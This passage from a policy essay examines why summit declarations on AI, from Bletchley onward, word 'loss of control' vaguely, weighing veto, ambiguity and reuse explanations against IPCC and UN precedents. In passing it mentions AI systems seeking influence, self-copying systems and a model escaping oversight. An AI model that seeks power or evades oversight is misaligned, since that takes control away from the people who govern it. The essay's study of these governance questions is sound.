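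These cases fit the veto explanation, but the statement on human influence grew stronger over the following decades under the same rule. In 2001, governments agreed that people had "likely" caused most of the recent warming. They changed this to "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013, and in 2021 they called it "unequivocal" that people had warmed the planet. Any of the governments that had resisted in 1995 could have tried to block these changes. Consensus can therefore produce strong wording, at least when the evidence keeps improving and the authors can refuse a change that contradicts it.

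Matt Clifford, one of the prime minister's two representatives for the Bletchley summit, told MPs that the IPCC had inspired what became the International AI Safety Report, though he was careful about the comparison. Governments do not approve the AI report line by line, so its writers can discuss extinction freely, but no government has to stand by what they write.

Governments agreed on a precise measure of the danger from climate change, but they are unlikely to do the same for "loss of control" soon. There is no agreed way to measure it, and the AI summits have no fixed membership or duty to reconvene. Damage is easier to measure, as California's thresholds show, but only after it has happened, when it is too late to prevent.

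### An account from Britain's negotiator

Clifford, an entrepreneur who worked on the summit for about ten weeks, gave evidence to MPs six days after it ended. His evidence, published in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), is the most detailed public account by a negotiator. He mentioned that China's views differed from those of Britain and the United States, and just afterwards said Britain "had to keep the declaration relatively high-level". He also said the definition of frontier AI had been contentious before the process began.

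The committee's chair asked which points had been hardest to agree on. Clifford would not describe the negotiations themselves but named three unresolved themes, without mentioning loss of control. Participants disagreed about whether open-source models were good or bad, and about whether bias, discrimination and unequal economic effects were safety issues. They also asked whether so few companies should control the most powerful models, and what that meant for poorer countries.

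Clifford's definition of safety also helps interpret the declaration's phrase "alignment with human intent". He divided safety into two questions. The first was what powerful systems can do and who has access to them, and the second was how far their actions "align with the intentions of the user". This refers to the user's intent, so by his standard a system that misunderstands a request is misaligned even if it has no goal of its own. He illustrated the declaration's reference to catastrophic risk with a terrorist building a bioweapon, which is misuse. He also mentioned the danger of handing more and more of society and the economy over to AI, but in that discussion he did not describe systems that seek power.

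In a later interview with ChinaTalk, Matt Clifford said the organisers had always expected the truly global part of the agreement to be "thin", while Western countries could agree on more among themselves. When he visited Beijing before the summit, people there were more willing to talk than he had expected. They wanted to discuss risks much like those described in posts on online AI safety forums, and staff of the Beijing Academy of AI brought up systems that copy and improve themselves. By contrast, he found that relatively few countries had considered how AI would change them.

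Clifford thought the declaration was worth having partly because of its timing. China felt behind in AI when it signed, and he doubted that even the same thin text would have been possible six months later. Richard Bilder, a legal scholar quoted by Byers, had similarly argued that positions on a treaty can harden while negotiators wait, until they can't reach even an equivocal agreement.

Clifford represented the host, which wanted the summit to look successful, and governments that disliked a sentence may remember the talks differently.

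### The explanations and the AI declarations

The veto explanation has the strongest support. The negotiators dropped the clause about AI systems seeking influence from the October 2023 draft, but Britain kept it in its own discussion paper. Clifford's remark about a high-level text also supports this explanation, as does an article in Fortune (2023) that called the declaration a compromise between "frenemies and outright rivals". But no published account names a government that objected to the clause. The veto also can't explain why the Seoul ministers' statement was more explicit than the leaders' declaration, even though more governments had to accept it. How far a veto limits a text depends on what the parties believe and how much they care.

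The idea of shared conclusions fits some texts better than others. In the Finland–Norway call, leaders ask for mandatory testing and incident reporting but do not explain why an AI system would break out of a test. At Bletchley, ministers from every country agreed to the scientific report. A worried government and a doubtful one could both want it, since each might expect the evidence to support its view. The idea fits the Seoul ministers' statement less well, because the ministers described in unusual detail how a model might escape oversight but left the thresholds for severe risk to be defined later.

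Evidence for deliberate ambiguity is weaker. Governments publicly defended opposing readings of Resolution 1441, and Türkiye's statement suggests they may do the same over autonomous weapons. No government appears to have done this with "issues of control". The signatories had less reason to prepare for a dispute because the declaration is not "a treaty", as Clifford put it. Officials also seem to have settled the wording little more than a week after the October draft, so some of the vagueness may be accidental.

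The clearest parallel is the different names Washington and Beijing gave their planned AI talks in September 2026, which let each government use the one it preferred at home. Byers describes a similar arrangement in Security Council Resolution 242 of 1967. The French text calls for Israel to withdraw from "the occupied territories", but the English says only "territories occupied", which might not mean all of them. Some delegates had said they would accept only one of the two versions. The names of the AI talks matter much less, but they also let both sides avoid choosing between descriptions.

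Reuse explains very little of the wording about danger. The Bletchley phrase on control does not appear in the later summit texts, although EU legislators copied it into the preamble of the AI Act. Governments do seem to reuse positive wording. "Safe, secure and trustworthy" appears in the titles of both President Biden's executive order and the UN General Assembly's 2024 resolution. The drafters of the 2025 Paris statement could have copied Bletchley's phrase, but many of the countries they wanted to include had never agreed to it. Wording is easy to reuse only if most of the same parties are present, as in 1992, when governments put "serious or irreversible damage" in both the Rio Declaration and the climate convention.

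Fear of alarming the public probably affected the tone. British officials had identified public loss of trust in AI as the overarching risk, and Clifford assured MPs that his was "not a doom and gloom story". The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* reports a concern that overhyped security fears could turn people against valuable technology. But Sunak pressed other countries to accept the word "catastrophic", and a British government annex had a heading on "existential risk", which suggests that avoiding alarm was not the government's main concern. Officials may also have avoided "extinction" because they thought the evidence inconclusive, as participants in the summit's roundtable on loss of control did.

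The last explanation, that there was nothing to shorten, is partly true. It does not fit Britain, whose own paper contained most of the argument, but it is much more plausible for the countries that Clifford thought had barely considered AI. Those countries might have read "issues of control" as meaning unreliable software and seen no reason to question it.

China's position is harder to determine. At Bletchley, its vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, called for cooperation on the potential unintended harms of frontier models, according to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023). Those harms could come from misalignment or from an ordinary fault. The Beijing Academy's presentation shows that some Chinese specialists knew much of the argument by 2023, and a Chinese technical committee wrote about AI seizing control the following year. Neither source shows what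 the officials who approved the declaration had in mind.

### Where the evidence runs out

Suppose an official from one country asked the British drafters to delete the clause about AI systems seeking influence. The official might have found the idea absurd, worried about the headlines, or been unwilling to sign something unfamiliar. In each case the country would have used its veto to remove the clause, and the final text would be the same, so readers can't tell the official's reason from the wording alone.

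The published text alone can't show whether governments chose a phrase for its ambiguity or because it stated conclusions they shared, since either could lead to wording that a worried government and a doubtful one could both sign. The ambiguity was deliberate if each government knew how the others would read the phrase and chose it for that reason. Evidence of that would have to come from notes, messages or interviews.

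The weapons talks are easier to study because the chair's drafts are public and delegates explain their positions in recorded meetings. Anyone can follow the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" from one part of the draft to another and see which countries objected. For Bletchley, the public has extracts from one draft and one negotiator's recollections. British government records normally go to the National Archives after 20 years, so more of the papers may become public in the 2040s, although officials can withhold any that would damage relations with other countries.
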